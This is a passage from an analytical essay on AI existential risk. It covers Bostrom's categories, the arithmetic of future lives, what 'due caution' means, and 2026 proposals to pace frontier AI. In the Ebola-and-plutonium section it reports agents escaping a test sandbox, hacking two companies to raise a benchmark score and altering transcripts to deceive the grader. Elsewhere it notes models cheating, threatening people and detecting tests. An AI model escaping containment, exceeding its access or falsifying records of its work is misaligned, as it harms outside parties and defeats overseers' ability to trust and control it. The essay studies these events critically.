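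The definition is much less strict about probability. Bostrom counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although this turned out to be physically impossible. A danger counts as long as people cannot yet rule it out, so his list also includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off. Calling AI an existential risk is therefore a claim about how bad the outcome would be, and hardly at all about how likely it is.

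### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

Other writers also listed AI among such threats. The philosopher John Leslie included computers in *The End of the World* (1996), a survey of threats that Bostrom called excellent and drew on. The astronomer Martin Rees did the same in *Our Final Century* (2003), as did Richard Posner, an American federal judge, in *Catastrophe* (2004). Bostrom contributed the definition and a classification that covered more than extinction.

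Bostrom also ranked the sudden disasters, roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the simulation third, superintelligence fourth, and asteroids and comets tenth. Sceptical readers of Warwick had to decide whether they believed in robot masters, but Bostrom's ranking let them ask why NASA tracked asteroids while hardly anyone studied a danger he placed six ranks higher. He complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks.

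AI and asteroids are comparable on this list in what is at stake, but the evidence for their probabilities is very different. Bostrom used an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a 0.02 per cent chance per century, and he thought that extinction would probably take a larger one. There is no comparable record from which to estimate the risk from superintelligence. He said he meant the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, and he called his overall figure, at least a 25 per cent chance of an existential disaster, a subjective opinion.

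Some of the best-known estimates concern different outcomes. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites three together. Rees gave a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100, participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave one in six for existential catastrophe. A collapse that people recover from is neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that public debate still conflates mass death, the fall of states, biological extinction and permanent loss of control.

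### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes and took the names of two from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions refer to posthumanity, by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellects and much longer lives.

| Class | What happens | Where AI appears |
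|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence with mistaken goals kills everyone |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Nowhere |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow and mostly undesirable form | A flawed superintelligence takes over, or a few people impose their own values through one |
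| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Machine minds compete until the valuable ones have gone |

The whimper differs most from the earlier warnings, because no machine has to malfunction or attack anybody. Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans. Some, which Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things we value that bring no economic return, such as play. They would lose ground to minds that spent everything on competing. Even if property rights were perfectly secure, the hobbyists would own a shrinking share of a growing world. Without such rights they would die out, and the surviving minds might not be conscious.

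A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a society without the tax would outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that prevention might require a singleton, his term for a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Bostrom lists superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek, but his example of a bang may not fit the category. In it, a machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator. A bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to die out. The machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it also counts as life, such life has survived.

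In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. In his view, it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us.

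On this definition, a machine civilisation that replaced us could count as humanity. Whether the replacement was a catastrophe would depend on whether the result was "dismally and irremediably flawed", which is a value judgement.

### Four hard cases

Vassar warned that AGI could cause human extinction. On Bostrom's later terms, whether that would also be an existential catastrophe depends on what the machines do next. It would be one if they filled the galaxy with paperclips, but not if they built a civilisation full of worthwhile lives, because humanity, in the wide sense, would have flourished even though our species was gone.

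Moravec hoped for something like the second outcome. In *Mind Children* he described intelligent machines as our offspring, who will eventually seek their own fortunes while we, their ageing parents, fade away. He thought that little of importance need be lost. In the argument for haste quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he likewise wrote that a fast-growing *culture* has "a finite chance of surviving forever", but did not say this of the species. If the machines carry on what was good in human life, then in Moravec's future humanity goes extinct without an existential catastrophe. That is a big assumption, and he gave little reason to believe it.

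Good wrote in 1970 that a society of machines might outlast people and go on developing in intricate ways, but that this would have no point without anyone to take an interest in it. He thought the result would be "only a zombie world" unless machines can be conscious. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses almost the same case, a wealthy and capable future with no conscious beings in it, as an example of flawed realization.

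Good did not think the zombie world was the worst possibility. He thought many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had negative utility. The zombie world would have a utility of zero, "and hence preferable". Bostrom allowed for such a ranking, since he said that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition and that one might prevent something worse.

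Humans survive in Warwick's camps, unlike in Moravec's future, but Bostrom listed permanent enslavement among his examples of terminal outcomes, and a labourer whose brain the machines have trimmed cannot live the life he aspires to. The scenario also fits Bostrom's definition of a crunch, although none of his examples of crunches involves machines. If the humans underground won the world back after ten years, the disaster would count as endurable rather than terminal.

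| Early statement | Do all humans die? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Vassar: AGI kills everyone | Yes | Only if what follows has little value |
| Moravec: machine heirs replace us | Probably, in time | No, if the heirs live well |
| Good: unconscious machines carry on | Yes | Yes |
| Warwick: machines keep humans as slaves | No | Yes, if it is permanent |

Warwick's scenario might not count as an existential catastrophe if his machines were conscious, happy and accomplished, and there were trillions of them for every human slave. Earth-originating intelligent life would then have realised much of its potential, and someone who only adds up value might not call the result dismal. Most people would still think it monstrous because of what the machines were doing to the slaves. The category is based on how much of a possible future survives, so it is a poor guide to wrongs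 of this kind.

In 2015, the philosopher Peter Singer drew attention to the wording. He wrote that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans, and may turn out to have been good overall if human life goes well enough. Similarly, he argued, replacement by another conscious intelligent species "is not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". If the machines killed everyone to bring this about, the killing would be a very small part of the loss that concerned Bostrom. Singer concluded that whether AI is friendly to us matters less than whether it promotes the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including itself.

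Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if we can create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. Few people accept this, but it is hard to reject by appealing only to lost potential. Rejecting it also requires some reason to care about the people and species that already exist.

### From eight billion lives to 10¹⁶

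In 2002, Bostrom treated future generations as one consideration among several, noting that counting their welfare multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much we discount future benefits. They were central to his argument by 2013, when he extended the grid beyond "global" to "pan-generational", a scope covering almost all future generations, and required every existential risk to have that scope.

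He took the reasoning from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. Most people therefore think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years.

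Bostrom put numbers to this. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, supports a billion people at a time, and gives each of them a life of about a hundred years:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that somebody lowers the probability of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

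or a hundred million. The same reduction would save, on average, 80 of the people now alive. More than 99.999 per cent of the benefit therefore goes to people who do not exist yet. Good and Warwick had warned living readers about their own future or their grandchildren's, but in this calculation the readers hardly count.

Bostrom called the figure conservative because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including them raised his estimate to at least 10⁵² lives. He calculated that even if this number had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His assumptions actually give 10³⁰. The error, a factor of ten billion, doesn't change his conclusion, which may be a reason to be wary of arguments that use numbers this large.

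Bostrom concluded with a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule follows from his calculation only if the value of lives can be added together and each life counts equally, regardless of when it is lived or whether the person would have existed anyway. People who see no reason to create happy people will reject the last condition. In *Preventing human extinction*, Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) openly accepted the implication, holding that the absence of all later generations would be far worse than billions of painful deaths.

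Bostrom also offered reasons that don't depend on adding up the value of future lives. He cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who had described the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. He added that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors preserved for us, and that most people would strongly prefer that humanity continue. These reasons are easier to accept, but they don't show that preventing extinction is worth a million times more than anything else.

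### Surviving once, or ten million times

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Thorstad points out that humanity must survive ten million centuries to produce 10¹⁶ lives. If each century carries a risk *r* of extinction, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all, *r* must be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, which doesn't affect the argument.) Many people who worry about existential risk put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher.

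Suppose we lower the risk by 10⁻⁸ in this century only, and the risk in every later century stays at *r*. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, with 10⁹ lives in each, so the reduction is worth 10/*r* lives.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future lives | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4 billion | 50 lives |
| 1 per cent | About 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
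| 0.1 per cent | About 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

In the top row, there are fewer future lives than people alive today. *High risk, low reward* unexpectedly concludes that pessimism weakens the case for working on existential risk. Someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasts all year, he will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he has more reason to enjoy the time he has left.

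Pessimists can escape this by assuming what Thorstad calls a time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century. Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon. People usually think the present is dangerous because technology keeps getting more powerful, which gives no reason to expect the danger to pass.

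Thorstad deliberately left out one possible exception, that AI might end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, relies on this exception. It distinguishes dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear war, from those that people face once. Superintelligence may be a danger we face once, because either it proves impossible, or it kills us, or we survive its arrival and the danger is largely over. A benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage might then remove the other dangers as well.

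The reply suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure our long-term survival. At 5 per cent, Bostrom's hundred million lives become five million, which is still an enormous benefit. But when a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the writer answered that it was a subjective judgement. Thorstad has shown that the calculation depends almost entirely on this number, and neither side has much evidence about it. The Earth's future population is also uncertain. Thorstad cites demographers who expect only twenty to thirty billion more births if birth rates settle where they seem to be heading, although their projection does not cover minds on computers.

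### Whose potential

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and it takes its idea of value from utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They object that the field claims to speak for humanity although most people do not hold these views, and that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risks.

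In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres accuses the same circle of using "human extinction" misleadingly. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors, and normative extinction, in which it leaves successors that lack something important. According to Torres, the movements that grew out of transhumanism care only about the last two. The hard cases largely support this as a reading of Bostrom's definition, which does not count the terminal extinction in Moravec's future as a loss. But the definition does not show that Bostrom was indifferent to the deaths of living people, since it allows those deaths to be condemned for other reasons.

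Both criticisms apply much less to extinction than to the rest of the category. People don't have to be transhumanists to oppose an AI that kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind. Bostrom argued that most people would probably support preventing existential catastrophes after reasonable deliberation, and he is surely right about catastrophes of this kind. He also acknowledged that people dispute the values that define flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Stagnation is meant to be a purely descriptive class, but it is a disaster only to those who think humanity ought to reach technological maturity.

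The early writers had treated relinquishment as a possible remedy. But CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, points out that under Bostrom's definition, any social movement that permanently stopped the development of intelligence would itself be an existential risk. Butler's proposal to destroy every machine would qualify as a crunch if it succeeded permanently. So would a lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence, if humanity could not reach technological maturity without superintelligence.

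In 2013 Bostrom wrote that even a delay of several million years would be brief compared with what is at stake, so on his figures a temporary halt that made AI slightly safer would be well worthwhile. In 2002, however, he had wanted superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. The two positions are compatible, because a pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people face from other dangers during the pause.

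## What "due caution" would require

Vassar told Barrat that people should try to develop AGI "with all due care", by which he meant "much more scrupulous caution than would be necessary for dealing with Ebola or plutonium". The remark opens the passage of *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Greater Kashmir reprinted. In an endorsement for the publisher, Vassar called Barrat's book "A Silent Spring for the twenty-first century", after Rachel Carson's 1962 book, which attacked the careless use of pesticides but did not call for banning them all.

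His more frightening sentence comes from the Big Think video of February 2015, made after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He said that if somebody invents greater-than-human AGI "without due caution", human extinction "in very short order" is "all but certain". Big Think's headline, "Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us", leaves out the condition, as does the subheading of Futurism's *Another Expert Joins Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in Warning*.

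### The same conditional, different risks

With this condition, Vassar's sentence leaves open how likely people are to be careless and how much danger remains if they are careful. He went on to call the replacement of humanity the "default scenario", which suggests that he expected carelessness, but he gave no probability.

Let *c* be the probability that the builders of AGI are careless, *d* the chance of extinction if they are, and *s* the chance of extinction if they take care. Then, supposing that somebody does build AGI,

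total risk = *c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *s*.

Here are two people, with invented numbers, who both accept Vassar's sentence:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the builders are careless (*c*) | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of extinction if they are careless (*d*) | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of extinction if they are careful (*s*) | 1% | 20% |
| Total risk | 10.4% | 80% |

Anna and Ben agree about how dangerous carelessness would be, but Ben's total is nearly eight times Anna's. Both have reason to want more care, because guaranteeing it would reduce Anna's risk to 1 per cent and Ben's to 20 per cent. A third person might think that nobody yet knows how to be careful enough, and put *s* at 95 per cent as well. Her total is 95 per cent whatever the builders do, so she has reason to campaign against building at all but none to campaign for careful building. Much of the disagreement over remedies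 is about the value of *s*.

Some people do give an overall estimate. One expert, whose survey answer appears in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thought human extinction through AI was not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". This is a much stronger claim about what will happen than Vassar's, though it sounds milder.

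If "due caution" means whatever would have prevented the disaster, Vassar's sentence is true by definition and gives the builders no guidance. His argument in the video makes the term more specific. It starts from Omohundro's account of goal-directed systems, which rank outcomes by a value function. Vassar claimed that this function picks out a single arrangement of all the matter in the universe. Unless people have planned very carefully for an arrangement that suits them, an AI with enough power will produce a different one. On this account, due caution means getting the machine's values right before it has the power to act on them.

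The argument is looser than Vassar thought. A value function can rank many arrangements equally, and a machine whose only goal is to prove some theorem may rank a universe with people the same as one without them. To conclude that the machine would cause extinction, Vassar also needs Omohundro's point that it will seek people's resources, and he needs it to pursue its goal consistently, which the models that Hägele and colleagues tested often failed to do. Vassar nevertheless held that nobody could "intelligently honestly and reasonably be uncertain" about the conclusion, and attributed the general failure to accept it to a lack of prestige.

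### Ebola, plutonium and AI models

The comparison with Ebola and plutonium is sensible as a remark about the stakes. Ebola kills about half of the people it infects, and a few kilograms of plutonium can destroy a city, but neither could plausibly kill everyone. If AGI could, it deserves more care than either, even from people who think that disaster much less likely. The comparison is less helpful for working out what that care should involve.

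Nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model has dangerous goals. A blood test can identify Ebola in a patient who has symptoms, and inspectors can detect plutonium by its radiation and weigh a stock of it to check whether any is missing. Developers instead have to question a model and watch what it does, and recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Making more plutonium takes a nuclear reactor and a plant to extract it from the spent fuel. Ebola multiplies only in a living host, and an outbreak soon becomes visible because people fall ill. A trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so the owner may not know about the theft. Running the copy still takes a great many specialised chips, which are the closest thing in AI to plutonium because they are expensive, hard to make and possible to count.

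Companies also copy models indirectly by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic called that summer for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", while insisting that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, whose files anyone may download. Due caution would require restricting access to dangerous models, as laboratories restrict access to Ebola.

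The difference in ordinary usefulness may matter most. Only people who study Ebola or make vaccines have any use for it. Plutonium fuels some reactors and powers a few spacecraft. The world can lock both away and lose little. Companies build AI models for use in offices, hospitals and homes, so locking one away would waste the large sum spent building it.

People who handle dangerous materials also agree on what to do. Staff in laboratories that work with Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply, and the air pressure is kept lower inside the laboratory than outside, so that a leak draws air inwards. Physicists know how much plutonium will start a chain reaction and keep smaller amounts apart. Some precautions followed fatal accidents. At Los Alamos, the same plutonium core killed Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946, each after a slip of the hand during an experiment.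 The laboratory began running such experiments by remote control only after the second accident.

Experts on AI have agreed on some procedures. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent thought that companies developing AGI should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93 per cent thought the companies should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. Despite this strong agreement, someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" means, because AI has no established danger threshold comparable to the critical mass of a nuclear material.

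Unlike a virus, an AI agent can search for a way out of containment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open Internet. They then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the agents communicated through a software repository that their separate environments shared, and afterwards altered the transcripts of their actions to trick the automated grader. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire Internet.

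AI has one advantage over plutonium, which is dangerous however well people handle it. The danger from a model depends on how its developers trained it, and a well-trained model may help guard against a bad one. Because people will use AI, caution has to mean making AI itself safe, whereas caution with Ebola and plutonium mostly means keeping them away from people.

### From destroying machines to hurrying them along

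In 1863 Butler proposed destroying every machine, which required no theory of safety. In his novel *Erewhon*, a country tries something similar and decides to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, after long wrangling over a mangle popular with washerwomen. The mangle is just recent enough to be destroyed. Butler was joking, but anyone who wants to forbid some machines and keep others has to draw the same sort of line.

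In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired published in April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He called this relinquishment, and it meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but that small groups might be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone, and that the products might copy themselves. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. He thought verifying relinquishment would be difficult but not impossible.

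The precedent is less encouraging than Joy hoped. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. American generals had also thought such weapons were of little use, but nobody thinks that of AI. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. He thought people had a better chance of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

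Good asked for much less. In the 1970 article that Muehlhauser excerpts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he proposed an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and the safeguards. The Singularity Institute, the closest match to his idea, opened thirty years after the article. Discussion takes few resources and slows nobody down, but in 1970 there was no system on which to test a safeguard.

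By 1982, Good would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it about the basis of ethics, which philosophers had failed to settle in 2,500 years. As with his docile machine of 1965, we would need to trust the machine before we could rely on its answer.

Warwick wanted at least an international body to monitor the work and perhaps control it, and he pointed to the way people had taken stock after the bombing of Japan. The comparison is apt but limited. International inspectors have been able to check nuclear material since the late 1950s because it is scarce and measurable. Inspectors of intelligent machines would hardly have known what to measure in 1998, though in 2026 they could at least count chips.

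Moravec drew the opposite conclusion from the danger and argued for haste, so that our culture would be strong enough to survive the next deadly virus or asteroid. Such natural disasters make a poor case for hurrying. Humans have lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried even a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, our chance of lasting so long would have been

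0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or one in twenty. Survivors are bound to find that they survived, so this is not quite fair evidence, but mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests that the natural risk is lower still. A century spent on making AI safe would therefore be worth its cost in natural risk if it cut the danger from AI by a tenth of a percentage point.

Moravec had a better reason, which was competition. Machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages, so a society that refused to build them could lose out to one that did. This explains why each competitor may hurry even if all of them would rather not, but it doesn't show that haste is good for humanity.

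### Yudkowsky from 1999 to 2025

In October 1999 Yudkowsky rejected caution of any kind. In the post to the extropians list praising Warwick's enthusiasm, he announced that a "great and transcendent birth" was about to take place, though perhaps not of anything human. "Why be afraid?" he asked. "Being afraid isn't going to help." He wrote that people walking along the edge of the abyss "may as well dance".

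Less than two years later he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design document. He still wanted to build a superintelligence, but now thought that making it behave well would be a feat of engineering. He believed that designers who tried to restrain a hostile mind had already failed, so the machine had to want to be friendly and to stay friendly as it rewrote itself. It should treat the goals its programmers gave it as a first approximation that might contain mistakes, and what they told it later as evidence of what they had meant. He also asked for a "controlled ascent", in which a machine that found itself improving very fast would hold back until its programmers had caught up.

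This is the most ambitious of the early remedies because it addresses the problem that containment leaves unsolved. But it assumes that programmers write the goal system and can inspect it. Developers of language models can neither write nor inspect a goal system in this way, so they cannot implement most of the safeguards Yudkowsky described.

He had given up on building it soon by the time he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a conditional like Vassar's, but without the words "without due caution". Their condition is instead about method, and they argue that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". In the terms of the table, they put *s* close to *d*, since they think a careful company using today's methods would kill everyone too.

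They propose an international halt. Governments would gather the most powerful chips in places that inspectors could monitor, and would be ready to use force against a data centre that broke the agreement. Nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024 without supervision. That number is a guess, as they more or less admit, and better algorithms would make eight chips more dangerous every year. Like the Erewhonians when they banned machines, they needed a cutoff and chose a strict one.

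Yudkowsky had kept some of his earlier views. In 1999 he had looked forward to "enhancive neurosurgery", and he and Soares later hoped that humanity might use the time to make some people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem properly. But he had changed his mind about what the first superintelligence would do if people built it with the knowledge they had.

The strength of the case for the halt depends on whether present methods can be made safe enough, and the experiments of 2025 do not settle that. In those experiments, some models cheated, threatened people and turned hostile, but modest remedies removed much of this behaviour. Someone can take these results as a reason for much more care without concluding that care is useless.

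### Who would slow down first

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might speed up until nobody could understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say that anyone should slow development yet. The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, used Yudkowsky's old image of a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

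They wanted government help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Even if every company would rather they all went slowly than all raced, each may still do better by racing, whatever the others choose. If the others slow down, it takes the lead, and if they don't, it avoids falling behind. Cade had described nations in this position in 1966. A promise to go slowly helps only if the others can check that it is being kept, and the tools would be for checking this.

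OpenAI endorsed the statement cautiously. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI believed that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The legislators behind three state laws on AI safety were less patient. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they called on the companies to coordinate, which they said was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

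Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models then were so simple that studying them for signs of deception was like learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026 models could deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers had something to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reply to those who wanted all the safety work done before anyone built anything, though lessons from models that people can still switch off may not apply once that is no longer possible.

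On 30 November he followed this with proposals for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the builders' choices change the odds. He still thought a pause infeasible and undesirable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before they release it.
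- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before its developers may use it to build the next one, except for work on safety.
- Regulators stop models that pass certain thresholds of ability unless safety has improved to match.

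The waiting period is the only one of these with a number, so it is the easiest to test. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, which would allow 26. If a model again had a fault that people needed six months to find, developers could build two more generations on top of it in that time with a 90-day wait, or about a dozen with a 14-day wait. Amodei's rule would set a minimum time between generations, which a runaway process lacks, but it would not by itself catch a fault that takes months to find.

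He gave no values for the thresholds of ability. Twelve days earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out, and that complaint still holds for the thresholds.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei described such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Altman and Brockman's reason, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control",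 even if its builders have aligned it perfectly. Their worry goes further than that of Vassar, who thought the right values would be enough.

Some critics think all of this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes most of the proposals but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or of how he would notice if it could not. This complaint is fair, because Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but a company worth a great deal of money would find it hard to reach that conclusion.

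### The charge of regulatory capture

Others objected that the rules would serve the companies asking for them, a problem economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made this charge twice. In September he told Amodei and Altman that they already had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down whenever they liked. In the same post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he said the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to. In November he added that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot.

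Sacks is right that the companies could do more without a law, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and the delay doesn't restrain rivals that don't follow. His suggestion that the leading companies agree among themselves also conflicts with antitrust law, which exists to stop such companies from agreeing to hold back production, and which he objected to suspending for them.

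The point about small companies is weaker than it looks, because Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies. If the leaders are as far ahead as Sacks claimed in September, the makers of small custom models would be exempt. A newcomer that caught up would have to pay, but its systems would be as dangerous as the leaders'. The exemption does have a drawback. As VandeHei and Allen mention, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

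The strongest part of the objection concerns the evaluators. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, a billion dollars over five years. None of this shows that an evaluator has been dishonest, and METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Still, nobody would let a plutonium plant choose and pay its own inspectors. Having a public body appoint the evaluators would meet the objection without weakening the case for inspection.

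A rule can be necessary even if it enriches the people who ask for it, so accusations of regulatory capture are more useful for deciding how to write such a law than whether one is needed. By the start of December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no such law. An American company needs a federal licence to possess plutonium but not to train a frontier model.

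## Who was believed, and how the quotations circulated

In 2000, Warwick was the person in Britain best known for warning about AI, and that December the country's main society of AI researchers publicly disowned him. By late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were warning about their own products, and members of Congress were drafting bills in response.

### Warwick and his colleagues

The Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures, a televised series in which a scientist talks to children. Colton (2000) objected in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on 21 December 2000, on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI organisation, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. He wrote that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view, that Warwick was "not a spokesman for our subject", and that giving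 him influence through the lectures endangered the public perception of science.

Colton hardly discussed whether Warwick was wrong that machines will overtake people. He called Warwick a masterful self-publicist and pointed out that a badge on his shirt would have done the same job as the chip in his arm. The remark about the chip is fair but has no bearing on the takeover forecast. Whitby and Oliver published arguments against that forecast in the same year, and Colton used none of them.

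Colton called both Warwick and Roger Penrose, who held that computers will never be intelligent, "computologers", people who exploit computer science to predict the future as astrologers draw on astronomy. Penrose, an Oxford mathematician, was far more eminent than Warwick, so the committee was not simply looking down on a minor professor. AI researchers, Colton wrote, refrained from long-term predictions and worked on tasks such as proving theorems and finding protein structures. This is consistent, but a society that makes no long-term predictions is badly placed to reject one. It could report that most researchers disagreed with Warwick, which was probably true, but it had no forecast of its own to set against his.

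Journalists also judged Warwick more than his argument. Salon collected some of the British coverage of his implant, in which the Guardian called it "a stunt in cybernetics" and the Glasgow Herald called him a "publicity-hungry scientist". In Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a mostly friendly review of his next book, Sian Griffiths wrote that the takeover idea "sounds supremely silly" when put baldly. She suggested that his exaggerations came from his vocational route into academic life, and wondered whether he had a chip on his shoulder.

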